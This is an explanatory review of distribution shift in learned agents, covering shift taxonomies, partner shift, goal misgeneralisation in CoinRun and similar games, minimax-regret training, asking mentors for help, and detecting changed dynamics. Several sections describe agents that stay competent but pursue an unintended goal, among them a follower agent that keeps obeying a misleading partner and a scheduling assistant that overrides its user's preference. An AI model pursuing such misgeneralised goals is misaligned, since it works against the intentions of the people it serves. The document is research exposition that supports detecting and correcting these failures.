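# Distribution shift in learned agents: what happens in new environments and among new partners, and how it is detected and handled

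## What changes when a learned agent is moved to a new setting

A learned agent chooses its actions by a rule it acquired in training rather than one a programmer wrote. Game-playing programs, robot controllers, robotaxis and language models that operate software tools are learned agents. Training takes place in a particular setting, such as a simulator, a stretch of road, a set of recorded conversations or a group of other agents. The agent then operates in a different setting, or in the same one after it has changed. Distribution shift is a difference between the process that generated the agent's training experience and the process it encounters in use. Some shifts do no harm and others ruin the agent's performance, depending largely on what shifted.

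In *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI*, Taschin, Lazraq and colleagues (2025) study learned agents that control the traffic signals at a junction. The *state* is the full situation at the junction at a given moment, including every vehicle's position and speed. The agent usually receives only part of this information as an *observation*, such as the number of cars queuing in each lane. Its *action* is to give green to some movements and red to the rest. The junction then enters a new state, and the agent receives a *reward*, a number that scores the result (for example, minus the total waiting time). The *policy* is the rule that maps the agent's observations to its actions. In reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the policy to try to maximize the sum of future rewards.

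Suppose the agent learned at a junction where most traffic runs north to south, and the city installs it where the busy road runs east to west. Taschin and colleagues expect longer queues and congestion, even though the software and the task are the same.

### Five places where a shift can enter

"The setting changed" is too vague to act on. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, make it precise by taking a single step of interaction and writing down the joint probability of everything in it:

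p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′)

From left to right, the equation's factors describe the world being in state s, the sensors turning s into an observation o, the agent picking an action a, the world moving to a new state s′, and a reward r following. The equation comes from the chain rule of probability plus two assumptions. The first is that the next state doesn't depend on the observation once the current state and action are given. The second is that the reward doesn't depend on the observation once the state, action and next state are given. The factor p(s) is separate only at the start of an episode, when the environment resets. After that, each state is the s′ of the previous step.

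Each factor has a different mechanism, and any of them can change while the other four stay the same. Wibowo and colleagues built all five changes into a toy world, a 30-by-30 grid in which an agent walks to a goal past ten obstacles. The traffic-light examples below are only illustrations.

- **Initial states, p(s).** Episodes begin from different situations. In the grid, the agent starts on the right-hand side instead of at the bottom. A traffic controller that always started on empty roads in training might start up in the middle of rush hour.
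- **Observation mechanism, p(o | s).** The same situation yields a different reading. In the grid, the agent's view of its surroundings slips by one cell in both directions. A lane sensor that begins to count each lorry as two cars has the same kind of effect.
- **Policy implementation, p(a | s, o).** The trained rule is unchanged on paper, but its execution differs. Someone moves the network to a cheaper chip that rounds its numbers, and near-ties between actions now come out the other way.
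- **Transition dynamics, p(s′ | s, a).** The same action in the same situation leads somewhere else. Obstacles that used to stand still start to move by one cell per step. At the junction, road works halve the number of cars that clear on each green.
- **Reward mechanism, p(r | s, a, s′).** The same outcome scores differently. In the grid, the penalty for hitting an obstacle drops from 10 to 1 while the cost of each move rises from 0.0001 to 0.1. A city council might decide that a late bus counts for forty late cars.

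A change in the reward mechanism differs from the other changes because a finished policy does not take the reward as an input. If learning has stopped, the agent behaves exactly as before, and the new reward alters only how good that behaviour is. If learning continues, the behaviour moves towards the new target.

On this account, a change in the data alone is not a shift. Wibowo and colleagues give the example of obstacles that move one cell at every step under a fixed rule. The agent faces a new layout each time, but nothing has shifted because the rule is constant. If the obstacles instead moved at random or jumped two cells, the transition dynamics would have shifted. They also exclude changes that come from the agent's own learning, because an improving policy will visit new parts of the grid without changing the grid itself.

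That exclusion is stricter than common usage. People who train agents from fixed recordings routinely use "distribution shift" to mean the gap between the situations in the recordings and those the finished agent brings about. The looser usage seems worth keeping. A situation that the training distribution doesn't cover, or barely covers, is *out-of-distribution* (OOD), and a policy is unreliable there whether the world changed or the agent's own actions led to it. A *self-caused shift* is one produced by the agent's actions or by others' reactions to them.

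The evidence so far suggests that it helps to know which factor changed. Wibowo and colleagues trained agents in the grid with three standard learning algorithms (DQN, A2C and PPO), made one change after 250 episodes, and let learning continue for another 150. The table gives average success rates in per cent over the last 50 episodes before the change and over the 150 episodes after it.

| | DQN | A2C | PPO |
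|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 96 | 81 | 73 |
| After: initial states | 55 | 72 | 59 |
| After: observation mechanism | 44 | 56 | 76 |
| After: policy implementation | 87 | 82 | 81 |
| After: transition dynamics | 80 | 59 | 46 |
| After: reward mechanism | 75 | 63 | 68 |

DQN coped well when the obstacles began to move but badly when its view shifted by one cell, and PPO showed the reverse pattern. A test of only one of these changes would therefore have favored the algorithm that did worse on the other. PPO was still improving when the change came, so the figures above 73 do not mean that the change helped. For every algorithm, the agents that met no change did better on average than the agents that did. There were only five runs per condition, and several of the differences between algorithms are small compared with the spread between runs. The results are therefore much stronger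 evidence that performance depends on which component changes than they are for any ranking of the algorithms.

Results that Wibowo and colleagues take from existing benchmarks support the same conclusion. In HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, a PPO agent scored 5,751 undisturbed, 3,790 with random noise in its actions, and 901 with noise of the same nominal size in its observations. The comparison is rough because noise of the same nominal size may not be equally severe in actions and observations.

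Which factor a change belongs to depends partly on where one draws the boundary between the agent and its environment. Wibowo and colleagues class noise in the actions as a change in transition dynamics, because their a stands for the action before noise is added. They class a repainted table as a change in initial states, since the paint is part of the scene, and a tilted camera as a change in the observation mechanism, though both alter the image the policy receives. The choice of boundary matters most when other agents are present.

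### Before use or during it

A shift can also occur at different times: between training and deployment, as when an agent moves from a simulator to a real street or from one junction to another, or during operation, when the agent stays where it is and the world around it changes. Wibowo and colleagues call the first case out-of-distribution generalisation and the second non-stationarity, and they allow for both at once. The same change in the same factor can occur at either time.

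The traffic light is exposed to both. Taschin and colleagues point out that the junction's transition probabilities depend on drivers' behaviour, arrival rates and vehicle speeds, which vary. Some of this variation is predictable from the hour and the day of the week, but accidents and special events are not. A new junction may have quite different dynamics from the start.

The timing of a shift determines how the people responsible for the agent can detect and handle it. Before a deployment, they can test the agent and hold it back, but they have no record of normal operation in the new setting for comparison. Once the agent is operating, they have that record but no natural moment to pause. The speed of the shift also affects how easily they can detect it. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) separates abrupt drift from incremental drift, in which the distribution changes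 smoothly over an interval of time. An abrupt change leaves a visible step in the record, while a slow one may never make one week look very different from the last.

### Covariate shift and concept drift

Much of the vocabulary for distribution shift comes from systems that only predict. Let X be the input to such a system and Y the right answer. Their joint distribution splits into two parts, P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X), and either part can change. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) defines *covariate shift* as a change in P(X) while P(Y | X) stays the same. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) gives the example of a business that makes predictions about customers from socio-economic facts and whose clientele changes. In *concept drift*, P(Y | X) changes while P(X) stays the same. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives newspapers as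 an example, since the same article may or may not count as local news depending on where the paper is.

Researchers use the term "concept drift" inconsistently. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) applies it to any change in the joint distribution of inputs and outputs over time. Others divide these changes into virtual drift, where only the input distribution changes, and real drift, where the relationship between inputs and outputs changes. The narrow sense of "concept drift", which covers only real drift, is more useful for agents.

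Taschin and colleagues apply both ideas to traffic lights. If traffic volume changes, the agent observes different queues from those in training, which is covariate shift. If the same queues now develop differently over the next few minutes, that is concept shift. More training data from the missing situations can in principle fix covariate shift. Under concept shift, the old data are the problem, because the agent learned from them what each action is worth in each situation, and those estimates are now out of date.

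Roughly, a change in initial states resembles covariate shift, and a change in the transition dynamics or the reward resembles concept drift. The analogy is imperfect because an agent's actions help produce its next observation, whereas a weather forecast does not alter tomorrow's weather. If road works let fewer cars through on each green light, the change is at first only concept drift, and the queue counts look ordinary. A few cycles later, the queues may be longer than any in training, so the inputs are unfamiliar too. A monitor that watches only the inputs would detect this kind of shift late, through its effects on them.

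### Other agents are part of the environment

Drivers' behaviour sits inside the traffic light's transition probabilities, and the same holds for any agent that acts among others. Take two agents. The physics of their shared world fix P(s′ | s, a, b), the probability of the next state given both actions, a for the agent of interest and b for its partner. The agent controls only a. From its side, the probability of the next state is an average over whatever the partner might do:

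p(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b q(b | s) · P(s′ | s, a, b)

Here q is the partner's policy. *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the term "individual environment dynamics" for this one-sided view. The left-hand side is the fourth factor of the one-step equation, and it depends on q. Replacing the partner therefore changes the transition dynamics, even though P, the physics, stays the same. This is *partner shift*, a distribution shift that arises because the other agents behave differently from those in training.

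A corridor shows how large the effect can be. Two robots meet head-on, and each can keep to its own right or its own left. If both keep right they pass. If one keeps right and the other keeps left, they end up on the same side, nose to nose. Robot A, the learned agent, always keeps right. The robots it met in training kept right in 95% of encounters, so its chance of a blocked encounter was

0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.05.

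A new fleet arrives from another supplier, and its robots keep right 5% of the time. The chance is now

0.05 × 0 + 0.95 × 1 = 0.95.

Blocked encounters rise from 5% to 95%, even though the building and Robot A's motors, sensors and policy are unchanged. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) makes the general point that an agent's expected return can change while the objective environment and the agent's own policy stay fixed.

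If a share m of the robots in the corridor are new, the chance of a block is 0.05 + 0.9m. This chance rises steadily with m, but the best action switches abruptly from keeping right to keeping left once new robots make up more than half of the traffic. In the terms of the previous section, this is almost pure concept drift, since the corridor and the approaching robot can look exactly as they did before. Unfamiliar inputs soon follow, because being blocked face to face with another robot, which was rare in training, is now usual.

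Partner shift can happen once or continue during operation. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) explains that when partners do not learn, even if they act partly at random, the agent faces an ordinary stationary environment and single-agent methods suffice. The corridor meets this condition both before and after the new fleet arrives, so all the damage comes from the switch between two stable environments. Partners who keep learning change the dynamics during operation, and the best response changes with them. The agent cannot treat this change as noise that will average out because, according to *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), it comes from the structured learning process of the other agents.

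(Seen from above, with both robots in view, one would describe the corridor differently. The dynamics never changed, and somebody replaced a policy. Wibowo and colleagues accept that the classification depends on whether one takes a single agent's viewpoint or the joint one. For anyone who has to keep Robot A out of trouble, its own viewpoint is the relevant one.)

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation that paired two copies of the language model GPT-3.5, each fine-tuned as a driving planner. One had learned the American convention of pulling to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other an Indian convention of pulling to the left. Another model described each scene to them in words. The two planners failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while planners without the fine-tuning failed in 2 of 40. The models are old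 and the sample is small. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the clashing conventions from the effect of fine-tuning itself, though the size of the gap makes the clash the more likely cause.

### When the agents' goals differ

Hammond and colleagues treat the actions and adaptations of other agents as a key source of distribution shift, which single-agent methods either ignore or model as external. They consider the problem especially hard because other agents can behave in so many different ways. For example, a designer would need much longer to list the habits of every other driver a car will meet than to list the weather conditions.

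New opponents are less of a problem in purely competitive games. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy is guaranteed a minimum payoff whatever the opponent does. Games that reward cooperation, however, often have many incompatible solutions. The corridor has two, so Robot A cannot choose a side that gets it past every partner.

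Still, the two robots score best when both get through, and one short message ("keeping right") would be enough to coordinate them if there were time to send it. Hammond and colleagues are more worried about *mixed motives*, where the agents' goals only partly overlap. A common language may make it easy to agree on an arbitrary convention, but mixed-motive cooperation also depends on beliefs about which solutions the other agents will find acceptable. Those are harder to settle by talking, since a seller who reveals the lowest price she would take will probably get only that price.

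A negotiating agent whose training partners used too narrow a range of tactics could become catastrophically overconfident when the stakes are high. Suppose every counterpart in training accepted 30% of the gains from a deal. The agent learns to offer 30% and hold firm. Then it meets counterparts who walk away from anything under 45%. Because it never encountered such counterparts in training, it keeps offering 30% and loses every deal, including many that would have left both sides better off.

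Hammond and colleagues add that the shift is unlikely to stop, because agents and their designers have an incentive to keep adapting to one another. All this is argument rather than measurement, and the one experiment described above, with the driving planners, involved a shared goal. But the reasoning seems sound as far as it goes. The first collision reveals a mistaken belief about a convention, but an agent that is wrong about what the other side would have accepted can mistake its own error for stubbornness in its opponent.

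### Four questions for each case

A change in an agent's setting can be described by which of the five factors changed and which of the two timings applies, with other agents counted as part of the transition dynamics. In an experiment, the experimenter knows what changed because they made the change. Outside the laboratory, a drop in performance may be the only evidence, and Wibowo and colleagues regard inferring the changed component from such symptoms as an open problem.

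Robot A failed because its behaviour did not change in the new setting. Other agents lose their skill, while some stay competent but pursue a goal that their designers did not intend, a failure known as *goal misgeneralisation*. A falling score is not enough to distinguish these failures.

An alarm for detecting a shift can be judged by its *detection delay*, the time between the shift and the alarm, and its *false alarm rate*, how often it goes off when nothing has shifted. Suppose Robot A's alarm sounds after three blocked encounters in a row. If encounters are independent, any given three would all be blocked about once in 8,000 times with the old partners (0.05³) and about 86% of the time with the new ones (0.95³). This alarm is fast and rarely false, but it sounds only after three blocked corridors. A warning before the first block would have to come from another source, such as a notice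 that a new fleet was coming.

When an agent is moved to a new setting, it can learn again, or its designers can prepare it in advance with more varied training. It can also have a *fallback*, which is to stop, hand over control, ask for help, or restrict what it does once it judges that it should not carry on as before. Robot A could switch to the left, which would work until the mix of partners changed again. It could also stop and wait for the other robot to go round it, but if the other robot has the same fallback, neither will get through.

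## Game agents that keep their skill and pursue the wrong goal

CoinRun is a simple video game in which the player runs and jumps through a level from left to right, dodges enemies and picks up a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues used it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) to show that a learned agent can keep its skill in a new setting and still fail. They trained the agent by reinforcement learning on 100,000 computer-generated levels, so memorising one route would not help. The only reward was 10 points for collecting the coin, which also ended the level. In every training level, the coin was at the far right end, next to a wall.

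For the test, they put the coin at a random reachable spot and changed nothing else in the game. This changed only the initial states, one of the five factors that can shift. The agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it usually went past the coin too and continued to the right-hand end, where there was nothing to collect.

Langosco and colleagues plot how often this happened but don't state a figure. An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into some coins on its way, so they also measured how often their agent would have touched an invisible one. It missed the visible coin slightly less often than the invisible one. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm in *Goal Misgeneralization*, and their agent scored almost the same whether the coin was visible or not. In both experiments, the coin had at most a weak influence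 on the agent.

The agent learned the wrong goal even though the reward was correct throughout. On every training level, "get the coin" and "go right" lead to the same behaviour and earn the same reward, so training does not favour either one. The agent learns whichever goal the network and the learning algorithm pick up more easily. Langosco and colleagues expect this to be a goal that relies on simpler features or is satisfied more often along the way.

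The agent may have learned to "go right", but "go to the wall" would fit the same behaviour. When the end wall was made permeable to distinguish between the two, the agent reached it 114 times and went straight through every time, which favours "go right".

Agents in their other games failed in the same way, with different substitute goals. A mouse trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. An agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Its training did not settle whether colour or shape mattered, so whether this was an error depends on what the designers intended. In a game where keys open chests and only opening chests earns reward, an agent trained where keys were scarce kept collecting them when there were twice as many keys as chests.

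### Telling a wrong goal from lost skill

Langosco and colleagues say goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent trained on a reward R gets low reward in a new setting because it still acts capably but appears to optimise a different reward R′. They contrast this with capability failure, in which the agent no longer does anything sensible.

"Appears to optimise" needs a test, and they supply one by comparing two explanations of a path τ that the agent has taken:

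p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) · η(R)  and  p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) · η(d)

A failure counts as goal misgeneralisation if reward is low and the agent's path is, on average, more probable assuming it came from something pursuing a goal than assuming it came from a "device", a fixed rule d that maps observations to actions with no goal behind it. The first probability is averaged over the possible goals R with prior weights η(R).

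Langosco and colleagues tried this test on scripted paths in a small grid. A walker that headed efficiently for the goal's old location was rated goal-directed with probability 0.9999, as was one that found the goal wherever it was. A walker that wandered at random until it stumbled on its old route scored 0.07. The test can therefore distinguish agents that keep their skill from those that lose it, but only low reward distinguishes a skilled agent pursuing the wrong goal from one pursuing the right goal. The researchers acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger worlds, so in practice people judge by watching the agent.

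Shah and colleagues add the condition that the agent must also be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little extra tuning would get it there much faster than training from scratch. Otherwise they would call the failure one of capability. They use "goal" to describe the agent's behaviour and don't require the agent to contain an explicit representation of a goal.

### The follower agent

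Shah and colleagues also describe a case that nobody had designed as a demonstration. An agent called MEDAL-ADR must visit coloured spheres in a simulated three-dimensional landscape, in an order chosen at random each episode. It gains reward for each correct visit and loses reward for each incorrect one. During training, an expert bot was often present, visiting the spheres in the right order and sometimes dropping out partway through. The agent learned to follow the expert, remember the order and continue alone. Following the expert earned no reward in itself, though training included a side task of predicting the expert's position.

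In the test, the researchers replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in a wrong order. This is a partner shift, since the landscape and scoring stayed the same. The agent navigated the obstacles well but followed the anti-expert around the course, repeatedly incurring penalties. It scored far below a policy of random moves, which usually gets about 0 or 1.

A trained policy doesn't usually take its reward as an input, but this agent's observations included its past reward. At each wrong sphere it received a negative number, from which it could in principle have detected the mistake. A better policy would have followed the anti-expert until the first penalty or so and then started exploring. The agent most likely kept following because that had worked throughout training, which gave it little chance to learn that a run of penalties means the partner is unreliable.

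When Shah and colleagues instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. That is also a bad result, but a less harmful one, because a stuck agent doesn't walk into one penalty after another. The anti-expert did more harm because the agent was still competent enough to follow it.

### Why an alarm for unfamiliar inputs can stay quiet

A natural safeguard is a novelty detector, which compares each observation with those from training and raises an alarm when the difference is large. Both failures are difficult for such a detector to handle.

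A program generates each CoinRun level, so every level is new. The detector has to tolerate new layouts, backgrounds and arrangements of monsters, or it would raise false alarms constantly. The coin's position is the one difference that matters for the goal, but moving the coin changes only a few pixels, much less than those other changes do.

A detector might instead monitor the agent's internal activity. Training should have removed the irrelevant detail from it, but may have removed information about the coin as well. Langosco and colleagues tested the agent's critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward during training, on 950 images with and without a visible coin. Its estimates rose sharply near the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

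The follower agent may see nothing unfamiliar. The correct order is random, so the anti-expert's route in one episode could easily have been an expert's route in another. The spheres look the same, and the partner moves among them much as before. The combination of a partner in view and a series of penalties is new, but a detector that scores single images would miss it.

Monitoring the reward would work much better for the follower, detecting the error after about one wrong sphere. The same monitor is nearly useless in CoinRun, where the reward is zero at every step until the agent touches the coin. The first irregularity is therefore that the level doesn't end at the wall, and by then the agent has already missed the coin. Many systems in real use also receive no reward signal.

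### Training on levels that separate the goals

When two goals lead to the same behaviour on every training level, the obvious remedy is to add levels where they lead to different behaviour. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that the agent's behaviour improved greatly when 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins, and that more randomisation helped further. In the replication by Shah and colleagues, varying the coin's position within the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

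Added variety in training can help even when it doesn't involve the goal object. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples in a grid with monsters, where shields gave protection but no reward. The training episodes lasted 25 steps, so monsters were almost always around and shields were useful. In 200-step episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included stretches without monsters, behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes.

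The 2% figure should not be taken as a general rule. In the cheese maze, Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner, and the agent kept using the corner as its guide until that region was quite large. A deeper problem is that designers must know which kind of variety to add. Shah and colleagues point out that countless features stay fixed during any training run. They imagine a scheduling assistant that learned to book restaurant tables before a pandemic and keeps pushing for restaurants when its user prefers a video call. The follower agent's developers suggested training with a wider range of partners, which is sensible but requires someone to think of including an anti-expert.

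Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, hand the search for such levels to an adversary. Their method relies on *regret*, the gap between the best return that any policy could get on a level and the return that this policy gets:

G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

Here θ is the level, π the policy and V its expected return. Ordinary training maximises the average of V over a fixed mix of levels. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1, the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of levels, and a mouse always goes to the corner. Its average return is at most 0.01 below the optimum. Real training stops somewhat short of the optimum, and if it stops within 0.01, it can produce this mouse. If the mouse is then moved to mazes where the cheese is never in the corner, its return can fall to 0.

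Their first theorem generalises the example. If the share of levels that separate the two goals is no larger than training's stopping tolerance, some policy passes training yet pursues the substitute goal perfectly afterwards. The theorem establishes only that such a policy exists. Whether training finds it depends on the learning algorithm.

In minimax-regret training, an adversary picks the mix of levels on which the current policy has the highest regret, and the policy learns to reduce it. Against the corner-seeking mouse the adversary would choose only mazes with the cheese elsewhere, so the loss that training has to deal with is up to 1 instead of 0.01. The second theorem follows quickly. Since the policy observes the level, some policy is optimal on all of them, and the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has regret of at most ε on every mix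 of levels, and the mix it meets in deployment is one of these. (If the agent sees only part of the level, the bound has to allow for regret that no policy could avoid.)

Because the adversary maximises regret and doesn't just look for low scores, it gains nothing by choosing mazes in which a wall seals off the cheese. Every policy scores zero in such a maze, so the regret is also zero. An adversary that only looked for low scores could choose these mazes, and the agent would learn nothing from them.

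Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three grid games: cheese in a corner, cheese on a dish (where the substitute goal is the dish), and keys and chests. They varied the share of levels that separate the intended goal from the substitute, from 0.001% to 10%. Ordinary training on a fixed mix of levels produced agents that pursued the wrong goal until this share reached about 10% in the corner and key games and about 1% in the dish game. In the corner game, all the adversarial methods succeeded at 1%, and some succeeded at lower shares.

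The results depended heavily on the adversary's design. The simpler method, PLR⊥, stores high-regret levels from the original mix and replays them. ACCEL also edits stored levels to produce variations. Both have to estimate the best possible return on a level. When a maze-solving program supplied the exact value, ACCEL was robust in all three games at every positive share tested. Without the solver, the methods used the highest return the agent had ever achieved on the level. This estimate was too low on the separating levels of the key game, because chests are scarce there and the agent seldom does well by luck. The adversary therefore failed to select the levels it should have chosen, and ACCEL did worse than ordinary training in that game.

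So the guarantee holds for an ideal that current methods approach only in some cases, and the best results came from a solver that wouldn't exist for most real tasks. Two of the assumptions seem harder to remove than the estimation problem. First, the designers must be able to build the separating levels, or at least have a generator that can produce them. When the share of such levels was zero, the adversary had nothing to amplify unless its edits could create them. For the follower agent, the "levels" would have to include deceptive partners. Second, the reward must be right in these rare cases, which designers are least likely to have thought about. *CoinRun* (2023) offers some hope on this second point. It describes an agent, ACE, that kept learning on levels with relocated coins, without any reward information there, and generalised to the intended goal. That is one game with a highly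 visible candidate for the true goal, so it is too early to rely on the result.

### Asking a mentor in CoinRun

Designers who can't foresee every shift can let the agent hand over control when it meets one, much as robotaxis ask remote staff questions. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues tried this with CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024). They trained one agent on levels with the coin at the right-hand end, and a second agent, the expert, on levels with relocated coins. The first agent then played 1,000 of the relocated-coin levels, and at any step it could take the expert's action instead of its own. There was no penalty for asking, but they compared methods at equal rates of asking.

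Five of the methods used the agent's uncertainty about its next action. One had the agent ask for help whenever the probability of its most probable action fell below the 20th percentile of the values recorded in training. All five did better than no help, even when requests were rare, and they did not differ significantly from one another.

However, the agent asked at the wrong times, mostly at the far right wall after it had missed the coin and rarely when it met the coin. This makes sense because the methods measure uncertainty about the next action, not about the goal, and an agent can have a great deal of either one without the other. An agent that has firmly learned to go right has an obvious next move when it meets a coin on a ledge, which is to jump over it, but no obvious next move at a wall where the level was supposed to end.

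Trinh and colleagues then tried a novelty detector. It barely improved on the five methods when it used the raw image, but did clearly better when it used the agent's internal features. They also tested an agent that asked the expert for help at random, with a fixed probability at every step. This agent beat all the uncertainty-based methods and roughly matched the novelty detector. They suspect it did well because many random requests fall early in a level, when the expert can still steer towards the coin.

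Two request policies were trained directly on the relocated-coin levels to get an upper bound on performance, though designers normally couldn't train on those levels. Both far outperformed everything else, including the expert playing alone. The policy that received the raw image requested help on 11.4% of steps when the coin was in view and never when it was absent. The other, which received only the first agent's internal features, requested help on 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% without. It seemed to have learned to request help near ledges, where coins often lay.

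Trinh and colleagues infer from this that the agent's features don't represent the coin at all. If so, no rule for asking that relies on those features can respond to the coin. The inference may be slightly too strong, since the agent of Langosco and colleagues did beat its coin-blind baseline. The experiments also cover only one game and one learning algorithm. But the pattern of requests would be hard to explain if the features carried much information about the coin.

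To address the goal itself, Shah and colleagues discuss keeping several policies that all fit the training data and deferring to a human where they disagree. A policy that seeks the coin and one that runs right would disagree the first time the coin was moved, which is when human help is needed. But Langosco and colleagues report that their failures were consistent across random seeds, so ten training runs might well produce ten policies that all run right, and the agent would not defer. Shah and colleagues also warn that an agent that acts only when every policy agrees may ask for help far too often.

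### Learning when to yield, in nineteen environments

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for this question called YRC-Bench, for "yield and request control". A novice agent masters its training tasks alone. It then faces different tasks with an expert it has never worked with, and at every step a coordination policy decides which of them acts. The benchmark has 19 environments: 3 grid worlds, 11 video games and 5 robot-manipulation tasks.

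Each request to the expert carries a penalty equal to a fraction α of the expert's average reward per step, so at α = 1 a novice that delegates everything ends up with about zero. The final score summarises performance over a range of values of α.

Choosing a threshold for asking the expert for help is difficult when neither the expert nor the new tasks are available beforehand. Danesh and colleagues train a deliberately weakened copy of the novice on a few tasks, let the real novice act as the expert, and simulate handovers between them on the training tasks. Methods that used this simulation performed best in 14 of the 19 environments. The technique requires some knowledge of how badly the novice will do on the new tasks. They also excluded environments where they couldn't build a good enough simulation, which probably makes the technique look better than it is.

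They compared 23 methods and more than 2,600 policies. No method came first in more than 3 environments, and asking at random again did surprisingly well. Most methods fell well short of a coordination policy trained with access to the expert and the test tasks. Methods improved substantially in 10 of 19 environments when their candidate policies were generated the same way as that privileged policy's. Selecting better among the existing candidates mostly helped little. Rules of the form "ask when a score crosses a threshold" therefore appear too simple, whatever the threshold.

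In YRC-Bench, methods based on the novice's action probabilities beat the novelty detector significantly in 10 of 19 environments, which seems to conflict with the earlier mentor experiments in CoinRun, where the novelty detector did better. A difference in the shifts may explain this. YRC-Bench also includes CoinRun, but it makes the levels harder and doesn't move the coin. A novice may well be unsure how to handle a harder jump, and its action probabilities will reflect that. They give no such sign when it runs confidently past a coin that has been moved. The benchmark is therefore better evidence about agents that lack the skill they need than about agents with the wrong goal. Its experts are also all programs, and Danesh and colleagues note that these may not capture the variability and biases of people.

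### What a guarantee requires

An agent that keeps learning can sometimes discover its mistake without help. Shah and colleagues let one learn without resets in a world where it earned reward by chopping trees, which regrew faster when more were standing. As the agent became skilled, it cut down nearly all the trees, earned almost no reward for a long time, and eventually learned to chop sustainably. When the researchers changed the world so that no trees could grow back once all were gone, the agent cut down every tree and could never recover.

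Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, consider situations of this second kind, where a mistake may be irreparable. At each of T steps the agent receives an input, and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Every action has a payoff μ between 0 and 1, its chance of avoiding catastrophe on that step. The chance of getting through all T steps is the product of the payoffs, and the agent's regret is how far it falls short of the mentor:

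R_T = Π_t μ_t(mentor's action) − Π_t μ_t(agent's action)

The agent never observes the payoffs and learns only from the mentor's answers. The aim is for both the total regret and the rate of asking to approach zero as T grows.

In general, this is impossible. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the rate of asking goes to zero, the worst-case regret goes to 1, even when the mentor is perfectly safe. They divide the range of inputs into many sections, where knowing the correct action in one section doesn't help the agent in any other. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent takes a million steps across 10,000 sections and asks 1,000 questions. It never asks about at least 90% of the sections, so it has to guess there, and about 450,000 guesses will be wrong. Even if an average wrong guess carries a risk of only 1 in 40,000, which their construction allows, the chance of surviving them all is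 about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000.

The positive result also requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn in the standard theory. The policy must also satisfy what Plaut and colleagues call local generalisation, which means that if two inputs are close together, the mentor's action for one is nearly as safe for the other. The loss is at most a constant L times the distance between the inputs. The mentor also needs to be safe, because regret is measured relative to the mentor.

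Under these conditions, they give an algorithm that keeps weights on candidate policies. It queries the mentor at random with a small probability and uses the answers to update the weights. It also queries the mentor whenever the current input is far from every earlier queried input for which the mentor gave the action the algorithm is about to take. The weighting keeps mistakes few and the distance check keeps each one small. Together they bring both the regret and the rate of querying to zero.

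The convergence can be extremely slow. For inputs with n dimensions, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound on the rate of asking shrinks like T^(−1/(4n+2)), where T is the number of steps. Halving the bound takes 64 times as many steps with one dimension and about four trillion times as many with ten. The algorithm may do better in practice, since these are upper bounds, but they give little assurance for an agent whose input is an image, which has far more dimensions.

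The guarantee also would not transfer directly to the CoinRun agent. The agent in the theorem starts without a goal and learns what to do from the mentor, whereas the CoinRun agent has already been trained to go right, and in the mentor experiments it learned nothing from the mentor's answers. The bigger obstacle is the measure of distance. Plaut and colleagues don't need to know which features make local generalisation true, and they suggest that a novelty detector's score could stand in for the distance. But the score must reflect whatever changes the mentor's action. If it is computed from features that omit the coin, a level with the coin on a ledge and the same level without it are at distance zero, even though the mentor would act differently in them. Local generalisation then fails, and the agent runs past the coin without asking the mentor.

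## Simulated machines whose physics change: detecting the shift

Moving the coin in CoinRun changed only a few pixels, so a novelty detector had little evidence of the change. A change in a machine's physics should be easier to detect because it affects every movement the machine makes. Researchers test this in simulation by training a controller, letting it run normally, and then altering gravity or breaking a sensor at a chosen time. Because they know exactly when the change occurs, they can measure how quickly a detector responds and how often it raises false alarms.

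Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, designed a set of these experiments that later work has built on, using seven standard simulations. In CartPole the controller balances a pole on a moving cart, in Acrobot it swings up a two-jointed arm, and in LunarLander it lands a spacecraft. In the other four (Ant, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2D) it moves a legged body forward. For each machine, they trained one controller and recorded 10,000 normal runs, then 1,000 altered runs for each type of alteration. An altered run starts normally, and at a random moment the simulator switches permanently to the altered version.

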